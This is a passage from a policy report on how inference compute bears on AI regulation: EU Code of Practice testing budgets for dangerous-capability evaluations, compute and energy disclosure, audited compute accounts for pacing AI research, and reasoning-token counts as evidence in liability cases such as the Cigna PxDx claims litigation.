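The EU comes closest to requiring tests with large inference budgets. Its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories. The code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models fall under the Act's rules on systemic risk.

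In that chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, signatories recognise that risk assessments should include "the computing resources available at inference time", as far as they can reasonably foresee them. The Code's reason is that these resources affect what a model does, including how well its safeguards work.

Appendix 3.2 applies this principle to elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. Testers must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to avoid underestimating the model, "such as by adapting test-time compute, rate limits, scaffolding, and tools". (Scaffolding is the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps.) At a minimum, their elicitation must match both the abilities of people who might misuse the model in the scenario under assessment and the way testers expect customers to use the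 model. Appendix 3.4 adds that testing teams need enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, and suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

The Code also mentions inference compute as one possible trigger for lighter tests between full assessments. The developer chooses these trigger points, and the lighter tests don't have to meet Appendix 3's standards.

None of these provisions sets a number of tokens or requires results at more than one budget. That flexibility is sensible because a fixed number would soon be out of date, but it leaves a lot to the developer's judgement of what counts as state of the art. After UK AISI's results, a developer would struggle to defend a cyber test capped at 2 million tokens but could more easily defend one capped at 50 million, even if the model's score was still rising at that point.

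A larger weakness is the Code's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models. A developer can skip independent outside testing if the new model scores no higher than an older, accepted model on suitable lightweight benchmarks and has no known differences that would materially raise the risk. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually pull ahead at large budgets, where they solve harder tasks and solve them more reliably. Two models with equal scores at a small budget could therefore score very differently at a large one. The exemption is safe only if the developer compares both models across the same wide range of budgets.

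### What developers disclose

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, reviewed what eight developers had published about elicitation for one leading model each. Anthropic reported flexible token limits in cyber tests and extended thinking in tests on biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI reported results from 12 attempts at each cyber challenge. Google DeepMind reported 10 to 50 attempts in cyber tests. For machine-learning research, it mentioned both 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours, and each set totals about 32 hours. For the other five developers (Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba), the entry is "Not Mentioned".

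The blank entries show only that those companies published nothing about their test budgets, which may not have been small. Of the five, only xAI has signed the Code's safety chapter. The review is a year old, and at least one of the five seems to have changed its practice since then. McFadyen and colleagues cite Meta's 2026 safety report on its Muse Spark model among the evidence that more inference compute helps in cybersecurity.

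UK AISI wrote in March 2026 that some organisations report the limits they impose but that the practice isn't consistent. Reporting them takes little space. In UK AISI's own evaluation of Mythos Preview, the chart captions give the limit of 2.5 million tokens and the number of runs behind each average, which is 10 for older models and 5 for newer ones.

### A worked example

Suppose that a law requires extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 40% of the tasks in a dangerous-capability test. Testers run two models at three budgets, and tokens cost $1 per million. (UK AISI's most expensive runs, with a limit of 50 million tokens, cost just under $60.)

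| Budget per attempt | Cost per attempt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | $1 | 20% | 25% |
| 10 million tokens | $10 | 35% | 30% |
| 100 million tokens | $100 | 45% | 30% |

Only A crosses the 40% threshold, but if developers reported only the score at 1 million tokens, A would look safer than B and neither model would need safeguards. A gains 10 points from the tenfold increase between the last two budgets. If its score rises steadily with the logarithm of the budget, it reaches 40% at about 32 million tokens, which costs $32 per attempt.

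A score of 20% also doesn't show how the successes are distributed. Model A might solve a fifth of the tasks every time and never solve the rest, in which case repeating the short attempts wouldn't help. Or it might have a 20% chance on every task, in which case ten independent attempts would solve 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%, of the tasks at $10 per task. Real models fall in between. METR found that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Testers should therefore report how often the model solved each task as well as its average score.

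A rule could require the whole curve of scores against inference budget instead of one score, with budgets at least a hundredfold apart. Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's first reasoning models, argued for such curves in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 conference talk. He also proposed that companies' safety frameworks account for realistic high-compute use. The rule would have to specify whether testers read several points off one long run or do a separate run at each budget. METR (2026) notes in a review of ways to measure ability that the two methods can give different results, because someone who expects to work for a week plans differently from someone who has a day.

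The rule could also require the developer to find the budget at which the curve flattens. McFadyen and colleagues measure the growth that remains at the largest budget as

(score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

which gives percentage points per tenfold increase. They count a curve as flat if the result is below 1. Model A would score about 42% at 50 million tokens, so its remaining growth is 3 / 0.30 = 10 points and it is far from flat. Model B's is zero.

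McFadyen and colleagues use this definition only as a description, and it works for that, but it is too sensitive for a law. Their short cyber task set has 71 tasks with five attempts at each, or 355 attempts. If one attempt succeeds for the first time in the second half of the budget, the remaining growth is 0.94 and the curve counts as flat, but if two do, the growth is 1.87 and the curve counts as still rising. A legal definition would need more attempts or a wider tolerance, so that one lucky run didn't change the classification.

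A flat curve doesn't always mean a model is harmless, either. Two of five models levelled off on the simulated network attack, with up to 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, seems to have reached the limit of its ability, but Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

Finally, the rule could require a margin for a well-funded attacker. The Code's duty to match the abilities of likely misusers provides a basis for this, and the right margin depends on the scenario. A gang planning to extort a company might spend $1,000 on an attempt, which buys a billion tokens at the assumed price. Model A's gain per tenfold increase in tokens has fallen from 15 points to 10, so a reasonable guess for its score at that budget is around 50 to 55%. Such guesses are less accurate with less data. Someone with only the first two scores who assumed steady gains would predict 50% at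 100 million tokens, which is 5 points too high.

Attackers can keep improving an agent as well as buying more tokens for it. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that most audits ignore such improvements. Improving an agent is easiest where attackers have money at stake and can reliably check whether an attempt worked. Tests for such tasks should tell the model whether it succeeded and let it try again, because an attacker would. Such feedback would be less realistic in a test of pathogen design.

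### Cost, stopping points and falling prices

Cost is a weak objection to most tests. UK AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 each on average, so 355 attempts would cost around $3,600. Even at $60 each, they would cost about $21,000. A developer that has spent $14 million on a training run, the earlier estimate for 10^25 FLOP, can afford this.

Longer tasks are more expensive to test. UK AISI estimates that agents use thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work and billions on a week's. At $1 per million tokens, 100 attempts of 3 billion tokens each would cost $300,000. Large developers could pay that, but many outside testers couldn't. UK AISI is working on ways to forecast high-budget results from cheaper runs. In the meantime, the error in the example above shows why a regulator shouldn't rely on simple extrapolation.

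Testers can save money by matching the budget to the task instead of giving every task the maximum. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* gives two reasons why spending on inference rises. Models take on larger tasks, which would also cost more for a person to do, and they use more compute relative to the human cost. A budget set as a share of the human cost would grow with the size of the task. How token use grows with the time a person would need is still unsettled. UK AISI reports that tokens grow roughly in proportion to human time or more slowly, with an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0, but in its own examples, going from a one-minute task to a one-hour task multiplies the time by 60 and the tokens by about a thousand.

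A harder objection is that some tests have no natural stopping point. METR notes that a plateau score is undefined if scores never level off, and all ten models tested on UK AISI's set of short cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. UK AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", at which a model stops reaching harder tasks, but that doesn't help when scores keep rising.

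Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. On a hard task, this cost is high at small budgets because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that will fail anyway. Testers could stop near the lowest point. This works for a single hard task but can mislead when a test mixes easy and hard tasks. If every attempt by Model A used its full budget, a success would cost $5 at the smallest budget, $29 at the middle one and $222 at the largest. The cost is lowest at 1 million tokens only because the easy tasks dominate, and a tester who stopped there would miss every task the model can solve only with a larger budget.

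For a legal test, the better stopping point is the attacker's budget. The regulator names a sum for each scenario, and the developer tests up to that sum or as close to it as the developer can afford. The result might be "45% at $100 per attempt and still rising", which is enough to decide on safeguards. Engineers can't determine the sum from the curve, because it depends on a judgement about who the likely attackers are and how much harm they could do.

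Prices will also fall after the test. If tokens become ten times cheaper, Model A's score for $10 rises from 35% to 45%, with no change to the model. A curve recorded in tokens remains usable, because a regulator only has to apply the new price. The reviews required by the Code are a suitable time to do this. Signatories must review their safety frameworks at least every 12 months after a model's release and consider how people will use their models over the following 12 months.

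A new price is a reason to repeat the test only if it raises the attacker's budget above the largest one tested. Better scaffolding is also a reason, because it changes the scores, and so is a new version of the model, even under the same name. UK AISI received a later version of Mythos Preview after its first round of tests, and that version completed a second simulated attack that no model had finished before.

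## Disclosing inference compute to regulators and the public

A company could disclose its inference compute for each answer, for each model or for the company as a whole. Disclosure interferes less than a threshold or a mandatory test, because the company can still build and run its models as it likes. But collecting the numbers costs money and publishing them can reveal secrets, so a disclosure rule is only worth having if somebody would use the numbers to make a decision.

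### A token count beside each answer

Suppose a chatbot tells a patient that a mole is probably harmless and adds that the answer took 8,000 reasoning tokens. The patient has to decide whether to see a doctor, but can't tell whether 8,000 is a lot for such a question. Even a doctor who knew the model's usual count would learn little about whether the answer was right. The number might also do harm if it made the answer seem thorough, since a model's longest answers to a question tend to be its least accurate.

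A rejected loan applicant has to decide whether to appeal and on what grounds. It would help to know which facts counted against the application and whether the bank had the right income on file. A token count would not show whether the income was right, because a model could use 8,000 tokens either way.

The reasoning token count is useful to customers who pay by the token. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 8,000 tokens cost 8 cents, and a programmer who sends thousands of similar requests might try a lower effort setting. The large vendors already give these customers the count. A law could guarantee it to anyone who pays for hidden reasoning, but that would be a consumer protection rule about accurate bills and would have little to do with safety.

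### Energy per request

Some users might also want to know how much electricity their questions use. *Energy Use per AI Inference Task* (Laurent, 2026) cites a 2026 Microsoft Research study that estimated a median of 0.31 watt-hours for a typical chatbot query and about 3.91 for a long one with reasoning. The difference would run a 2,000-watt kettle for six or seven seconds, so few people would change their habits over a single answer.

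A service that handles a billion queries a day would draw an average of 13 megawatts if the queries were typical and 163 megawatts if they were long. A company that published only the energy of its median query would hide most of this difference. If 90% of its queries were typical and 10% were long, the median would stay close to 0.31 watt-hours while the long queries used 58% of the electricity. Someone planning a power supply would need the total, or at least a separate figure for each effort setting and its share of the traffic.

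Published estimates are also hard to compare because, as Laurent points out, some cover only the chip, some the whole server, and some the entire data centre with its cooling. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, documents a rating scheme called the AI Energy Score, which gives models one to five stars for efficiency. According to the documentation, inference energy is much harder to calculate than training energy because so many variables affect it. A rating is therefore valid only for a fixed model, task and set of hardware.

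Outsiders can run such tests only on models they can download. Engineers at the University of Michigan (2026) offer free software that measures the electricity open-weight models use, but outsiders can't use it to measure queries to proprietary models because they lack access to the private data centres. A company could run it on its own machines. Salesforce publishes estimates of the energy use and carbon emissions from training and inference for a few of its own models, but *Misinformation by Omission* (2025) found that the AI industry as a whole had become less open about its environmental effects.

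### The EU's Model Documentation Form

The EU already has a form on which developers report each model's inference compute, although its purpose is energy reporting. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their models' energy use. Those who follow the voluntary Code of Practice can do so on the Model Documentation Form in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025).

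On the form, developers enter the energy used for training in megawatt-hours. For inference, they enter a "benchmarked amount of computation" in FLOP, to at least two significant figures. They also describe the benchmark task and hardware, for example generating 100,000 tokens on 64 Nvidia A100 chips.

According to a footnote, the form uses FLOP because energy consumption during inference depends on more than the model. The form therefore covers only computation, the part that does depend on the model. This makes sense because the resources needed to generate a token depend heavily on how busy the chip is, but it means the form contains no figure for the energy that inference uses.

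In the EU, only regulators can obtain a model's inference compute figure, and only on request. The European Commission's AI Office can ask for it for its own work or on behalf of a national authority. The office must state its legal basis and purpose, and can request only what is strictly necessary. The recipients must keep the information confidential. Companies that build products on the model don't receive the figure, and neither does the public, although the EU's Code of Practice encourages developers to consider publishing what they document. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt unless their model poses systemic risk.

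For the model with 100 billion active parameters in the earlier examples, the form's entry for 100,000 tokens would be about 2 × 10^16 FLOP. A regulator could divide this by 100,000 to get the FLOP per token, which token records don't include, then multiply by a token count to estimate the computation behind an answer or a month of traffic.

The regulator gets no indication of how long the model reasons. Claude Fable 5.1 would have the same entry at every effort level, even though it writes far more at "max" than at "low". A second entry could give the median and 95th percentile of reasoning tokens per request at each effort level. Companies already count these tokens for billing, so reporting them would take little extra work.

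The two significant figures suggest more precision than the method supports, because developers choose their own task, so two companies with identical models could report different numbers. If the example model generates the 100,000 tokens as a hundred short answers, attention adds almost no compute and the entry is 2.0 × 10^16. If it generates them as one long chain, attention adds about a third, under the same assumptions as the earlier illustration, and the entry is 2.7 × 10^16.

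Common standards would solve this, but they don't exist yet. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, notes in *Energy and resource efficiency* that standards bodies have not delivered the standards the European Commission requested, so nobody has defined the detailed requirements for documenting energy use. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaching the Act's duties on general-purpose models. Many candidate methods exist. A list by the G7 French Presidency (2026) includes IEEE P7100, a standard that includes a method for separating AI workloads from other computing on shared machines.

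The inference entry can also reveal a model's size. The AI Office receives a fairly exact parameter count, while national authorities receive only a range, such as 100 to 500 billion. But national authorities can also receive the inference entry and estimate the number from it. At two operations per active parameter per token, an entry of 2 × 10^16 operations for 100,000 tokens implies 100 billion active parameters, which is the model's full size if it uses all its parameters for every token. This matters little as long as officials keep the form confidential. Publishing the entry would give competitors the same information, which is a good reason to publish it only in rounded form, if at all.

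### Accounts for a whole company

Anthropic's IPO filing already gives investors a rough breakdown of its computing costs. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the company's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development. The company estimates that less than a third went to serving customers.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a much more detailed and frequent account, which an outside auditor would check. They published it in November with the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and wants companies to slow down, or "pace", the development of more capable models. The proposal has four steps:

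1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the type of chip and the number of GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for an hour). For research jobs, it records the owner, the code and data, and any agents or further jobs that the job started. For inference, whether for customers or for its own staff, it records the access key, the model, the tokens and whether the output feeds into training. It also links internal inference to any AI research jobs that the model launched.
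2. The company converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100. AI classifiers and staff then sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that don't. A job that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities. The company also estimates how much of its compute sat idle.
3. The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, its conversion ratios, possible mistakes and an estimated error rate. It also describes a random sample of around 30 projects that it classified as non-capabilities work, choosing them in proportion to the compute they used.
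4. An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

The random sample is an easy way to check the second step. If the company had misclassified 10% of its non-capabilities compute, a sample of 30 would include at least one misclassified project 96% of the time. If it had misclassified 2%, the chance would be 45%. The check works only if a reader can recognise capabilities research from the company's own description of it.

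Dean and Larsen give two example disclosures, one for a company developing AI at full speed and one for a company that has shifted compute away from capabilities research.

| Use of compute | Full speed | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer inference that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
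| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The 1% is the difference between the 20% that Dean and Larsen give as the paced company's total for capabilities and the 19% in the row for capabilities R&D. Their description of the first example includes the 2% in the 19% for customers, but the shares then add up to only 98%. Counting the 2% separately brings the total to 100% and matches the 66% they give elsewhere as the full-speed company's share for capabilities.

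Dean and Larsen don't consider the basic version of this method robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant adversarial pressure. An error of that size wouldn't stop anyone from telling the two examples apart, but it could matter a lot near a legal limit. Their estimate of the benefits assumes a 15% cap on capabilities research. If the 6% refers to a company's total compute, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows. They published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and they say they aren't very confident in any particular detail.

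### Why internal inference matters

The inference a company runs for its own staff used to be minor, but it becomes one of the main inputs to the next model as AI agents take over more of the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing as making recursive self-improvement Anthropic's core business plan. If he is right, a regulator who saw only the company's training runs and its customers' usage would miss a large part of what it was doing.

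Several proposals for slowing AI development depend on distinguishing internal from external inference. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes the option of a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute for inference and reserve a minimum share for customers. Without a separate figure for internal use, a company could meet an inference requirement by running thousands of its own research agents.

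Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for internal AI research, and Anthropic has committed to 14 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested 60-day and 14-day waits in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by about one. The delays were this short because researchers would keep using the best model already in use. The forecasts depend on many assumptions, but they show why the log has to record which model did the internal work. A new model could make more research progress in a thousand GPU-hours than the previous one, and the published shares wouldn't show the difference.

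elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge a cap on research compute to be about as good as such a wait or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. An auditor would need the logs to check either one. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every plan for pacing needs verified accounts, even if it restricts something other than compute, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on chips that nobody was monitoring.

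Dean and Larsen define internal inference as a category that includes evaluations, coding agents and the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, but neither published example has a line for it. It seems to be spread across the two R&D lines. Those lines are enough to enforce a cap on capabilities research, but a regulator who wanted to know how much of the research was being done by AI would need a separate line for internal inference.

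Shares can also mislead when the total is growing. If a company doubles its compute and cuts the capabilities share from 66% to 40%, it appears to have slowed down, but its capabilities compute has risen by about a fifth. Lifland notes that auditors would have to verify a company's inventory of chips as well as how it uses them. The regulator should therefore receive the total in H100-equivalents, even if the public sees only percentages.

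A company's compute total could be useful to more people than a token count for one answer. A regulator could use it to enforce a cap, a rival company to decide whether to slow down too, and an economist to compare policies. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator who wants more compute for safety research and has to take it from either customers or capabilities research. Which choice hurts customers less depends on how much better their services would become once the frontier work was finished. To apply such a model, a regulator would need to know at least how a company divides its compute among customers, safety research and capabilities research.

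The total is also easier to check than a token count, because a regulator can compare it with the company's supply of chips, though neither figure helps the patient with the mole.

### Secrets, privacy and small firms

Companies will object that accounts like these reveal trade secrets. The objection is fairly weak against disclosing broad shares of compute, since Anthropic has already told investors roughly how its computing bill is divided. It is stronger against publication every two weeks, because competitors could infer from a sudden rise in the research share that a large training run had begun. Descriptions of randomly chosen projects could also reveal unpublished safety work. A regulator could receive the full account promptly while the public got quarterly shares after a delay. This arrangement would keep most of the benefit, since Lifland considers public release desirable but less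 necessary than verification.

Privacy is a bigger problem for the logs than for the published figures. A statement that 19% of compute served customers identifies nobody, but the database behind it would hold access keys and transcripts of customers' conversations, except where customers have arranged for the company not to keep them. An auditor checking how much compute went to customers usually needs only the number of tokens, the model and the chip time, and could reserve transcripts for cases where internal research might be mislabeled as customer traffic.

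The line between capabilities and other research is the hardest part to measure. Dean and Larsen admit they can't define it precisely. Work on making a model follow instructions more reliably, for instance, could make it both safer and more useful. Their rule that mixed work counts as capabilities settles many cases, but two honest companies could still classify the same project differently. Regulators should therefore give more weight to a large change in one company's shares than to a gap of a few percentage points between two companies, and should require companies to explain any change in their method.

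Large developers can afford to log their inference compute, and they will soon be paying outside auditors anyway. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The auditors' stated job is to monitor model safety, so checking compute accounts would probably be an additional task.

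Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first publish their compute accounts in the safety frameworks required by California's SB 53, then move them to financial disclosures or a legal mandate, where misreporting brings real liability. Starting with SB 53 would limit the burden to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. A startup that rents 200 chips could get its total from its cloud invoice, but its engineers would have to spend time classifying every job. Its research would also be too small a share of overall research for a regulator to need the result.

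## Reasoning length as evidence in liability cases

The last possible legal use of reasoning length is as evidence after something has gone wrong. Suppose a health insurer uses a model to decide claims, where the law allows it, and the model wrongly refuses to pay for an operation. The patient sues and learns from the insurer's records that the model used 5,000 reasoning tokens on the claim. The patient's lawyer argues that the decision was hasty, but if the records had shown 25,000 tokens, the insurer's lawyer would have cited them to argue that it was thorough.

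The relevance of reasoning length depends partly on the kind of claim. In a negligence case, the court asks whether somebody failed to take reasonable care. In a product liability case, it asks whether a product was less safe than it should have been, and a manufacturer can lose even if it was careful.

### Whose care

Negligence law applies to the conduct of people and companies, so nobody has to decide whether the model itself was careful. ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness* (2026), a guide to AI records in litigation, cites Moffatt v. Air Canada, in which a Canadian tribunal declined to treat the airline's chatbot as a separate legal entity. A token count is therefore relevant only if it is evidence about a choice that a person or company made.

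The developer trains the model, sets its default effort level and advises customers on which level suits which work. It might be careless if it recommended the lowest level for medical decisions after its own tests had shown that the model made many mistakes on them at that level. The deployer, in this case the insurer, usually chooses the effort setting. It also knows what the model is for and what harm a mistake would do, so a negligence case will often depend on its choice.

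Unlike the patient, a doctor who asks a chatbot about a dose in its fastest mode can see the setting. But if the doctor follows the answer unchecked, the mistake is the failure to check, and a slower answer wouldn't excuse it. The law firm Hogan Lovells expects courts to disagree about such cases. Some may decide that a user's overreliance breaks the causal link to the developer, while others may call it foreseeable, particularly if the warnings or safeguards were inadequate.

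### When extra reasoning is worth its cost

The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known formula for reasonable care in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose with nobody on board. A precaution is due when its cost is lower than the expected loss it avoids:

cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

Juries usually decide a vaguer question, what a reasonably careful person would have done, but the formula helps show which evidence would matter. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, going from 5,000 to 25,000 reasoning tokens costs $0.20 more per claim. If a mistake costs $5,000, then under the formula the extra reasoning is required only if it lowers the chance of a mistake by more than 1 in 25,000 ($0.20 / $5,000), or 0.004 percentage points.

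Here are three invented kinds of claim, all of which the insurer decided with 5,000 tokens:

| Kind of claim | Errors at 5,000 tokens | Errors at 25,000 tokens | Expected loss avoided per claim | Is the extra $0.20 due? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complicated surgery | 10% | 8% | $100 | Yes |
| Routine blood test | 0.010% | 0.008% | $0.10 | No |
| Simple claim, file full of irrelevant detail | 5% | 8% | −$150 | No |

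The token count is the same in every row, but only the first insurer was careless. The third would have been careless to use more, since extra reasoning sometimes makes models less accurate. Whether an insurer was careless depends on how much additional tokens would have changed the chance of a mistake, which the token count doesn't show.

The threshold of 0.004 percentage points is too small to measure in practice. If the model gets about 1% of claims wrong, an insurer would need to test roughly 100 million claims at each setting to detect an improvement that small by the usual statistical standards. With 10,000 claims at each setting, it could reliably detect a drop of about 0.4 points, which would be worth $20 per claim. So when mistakes are this expensive, any improvement that shows up in an ordinary test easily justifies the extra tokens. If the test finds no improvement, the formula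 is little help, because the true improvement could still be above or below the threshold.

The loss in the formula includes losses to people other than the insurer. If the insurer counted only its own losses, it might never find more reasoning worth paying for, because it saves money when its model wrongly refuses a claim.

A patient who proves that the setting was careless must also prove that it caused the harm. In the surgery row, more reasoning would have prevented about one mistake in five, assuming that it introduced no new ones. A civil court normally asks whether the carelessness more likely than not caused the loss, and one in five falls well short. The patient would have a stronger case if an expert reran the actual claim many times. If the model wrongly refused it in 90 of 100 runs at the insurer's setting and in 5 of 100 at a higher one, that would be strong evidence of causation.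 The expert would need the exact input and the same version of the model, but not the original token count.

### How the law treats human deliberation time

Courts have long had to decide what the length of human deliberation proves. In California, a killing can be first-degree murder if the killer acted deliberately and with premeditation. Under the standard jury instruction, number 521 in the Judicial Council of California's *Criminal Jury Instructions* (2026), the time a person spent considering whether to kill does not alone determine whether the killing was deliberate and premeditated. The test is "the extent of the reflection, not the length of time." A rash decision isn't premeditated, but a person can reach a cold, calculated one quickly.

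Time still matters under the instruction. Murder by lying in wait has no fixed minimum waiting time, but the wait must be long enough to show a state of mind equivalent to premeditation or deliberation. Duration is one piece of evidence about the killer's thinking, and California's appeal courts also look at planning, motive and the manner of the killing. Deliberation also makes the crime worse, and no court would treat a murderer's longer thinking as taking care, even if it made the murderer more thorough.

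American courts take a similar view of juries that reach a verdict quickly. In Wilburn v. Eastman Kodak (1999), a federal appeals court held that a brief deliberation does not by itself show that the jury failed to consider the evidence properly. One good reason for this rule is that jurors have already listened to the whole trial, so their time in the jury room measures only the last part of their work. A count of reasoning tokens similarly leaves out what the model learned in training and the computation it used to read the file.

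### Claim reviews in 1.2 seconds

A very short review time is sometimes useful evidence. In March 2023, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported for ProPublica that a system called PxDx let doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, they rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* quotes a former Cigna doctor who described the process as clicking and submitting: "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

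ProPublica also published Cigna's reply, in which the company called the reporting "biased and incomplete". Cigna said it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the system automatically approves claims with correct diagnosis codes.

The 1.2 seconds matter because many states require an insurer's medical director to review the patient's file before refusing a claim on medical grounds, and a person needs some minimum time to do that. One Cigna doctor rejected about 60,000 claims in a single month. At a minute per file, reviewing them would have taken 1,000 hours, more than the 744 hours in a 31-day month. The doctor therefore can't have reviewed them all, though the timing doesn't show whether any reviews were done badly.

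Cigna also measured how long its doctors took on other cases. In *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, Rucker and Armstrong (2024) report that Debby Day, a former medical director, said her bosses cared more about speed than about being right. In one case, a newborn needed an evaluation for epilepsy, but a nurse had listed the mother as the patient. Day spent extra minutes checking the file, which let her correct the mistake and avoid an almost certain refusal. According to Day, Cigna told her to work faster.

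Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in 2023. The Hospitalist reported that their complaint relies on a state rule requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of claims. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the patients argue that Cigna refused benefits based on an algorithm instead of a doctor's decision about each patient. Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx, the process at issue, is an "algorithm".

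No court has yet decided whether the reviews were lawful. In a March 2025 order, described in Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd dismissed all the plaintiffs' claims for denied benefits but let part of the case continue. By 24 August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides asked for a deadline of 29 October for the plaintiffs to apply to represent a class of patients, with arguments on that question running until March 2027. The trial is currently scheduled for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

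A review time of 1.2 seconds doesn't show that a model failed to consider a claim, as it might for a doctor. At 50 tokens per second, a model writes only 60 tokens in that time, but it may already have processed the whole file, because it can read thousands of tokens of input at once. Nobody knows a minimum number of reasoning tokens below which a model can't have considered a claim. If the law requires a doctor to review the claim, a model's reasoning wouldn't meet that requirement, even if it were 25,000 tokens long.

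The closest equivalent for a machine is the number of input tokens. If a patient's medical file comes to 30,000 tokens and the record shows that the model received only 2,000, it can't have processed the whole file, regardless of what it wrote afterwards. An investigator would have to include in the count any text the model fetched with tools or took from a cache. Like the Cigna figure, this count can show that a step that should have happened did not.

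Human review time is still good evidence when a person has to approve a model's decisions, but companies may not record it. One of ComplexDiscovery's model essays describes a log that records who approved a decision and when, but not how long the approver took after seeing it. Such a log can prove that somebody approved each refusal, but not that they spent more than 1.2 seconds on it.

### Product defects in the EU

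The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 product liability rules. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The injured person doesn't have to show that anyone was careless.

Refusing to pay for the operation probably wouldn't support a claim, because the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses. A better example is an app that recommends insulin doses. Its maker sets the underlying model to low effort, the app recommends a dangerous dose, and the patient ends up in hospital. Neither the maker nor the patient can win just by showing how many reasoning tokens the model wrote, because users are entitled to expect a safe dose however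 long the model reasons. A court has to consider all the circumstances, including the app's technical features, so it may look at the effort setting, but the setting matters only if it helps to explain why the app was unsafe.

The maker of the app counts as its manufacturer, and the model's developer can be liable too if the model was a defective component. A product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so the patient can't prove a defect just by showing that a newer model would have reasoned better. But a manufacturer remains liable for a defect it introduces through a software update. That could matter if a company lowered its app's default reasoning effort a year after release to save money and dangerous doses became more common.

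US product liability law is closer to the negligence calculation. Many states test a product's design by asking whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. A higher default effort level could be such an alternative, but the patient would again need evidence of how much safer it would have made the app.

Patients rarely have that evidence, and the directive helps them in two ways. First, once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. According to the directive's explanatory recitals, published by the Council of the European Union, the defendant may have to create new documents by compiling the evidence it holds. A court could therefore presumably order the maker to tabulate its dosing errors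 by effort setting, which would be much more useful than the token count for one answer.

The second kind of help is a set of presumptions, which the defendant can rebut. A court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- the defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence that it had to disclose
- the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred
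- an obvious malfunction caused the harm during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use

A court must also presume a defect, or its causal link to the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The recitals give the inner workings of an AI system as an example of such complexity. None of the presumptions depends on how long a model reasoned. The patient in the example might rely on the presumption for obvious malfunctions, since a dosing app that recommends a dangerous dose in ordinary use has plainly malfunctioned.

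### Which records the law requires

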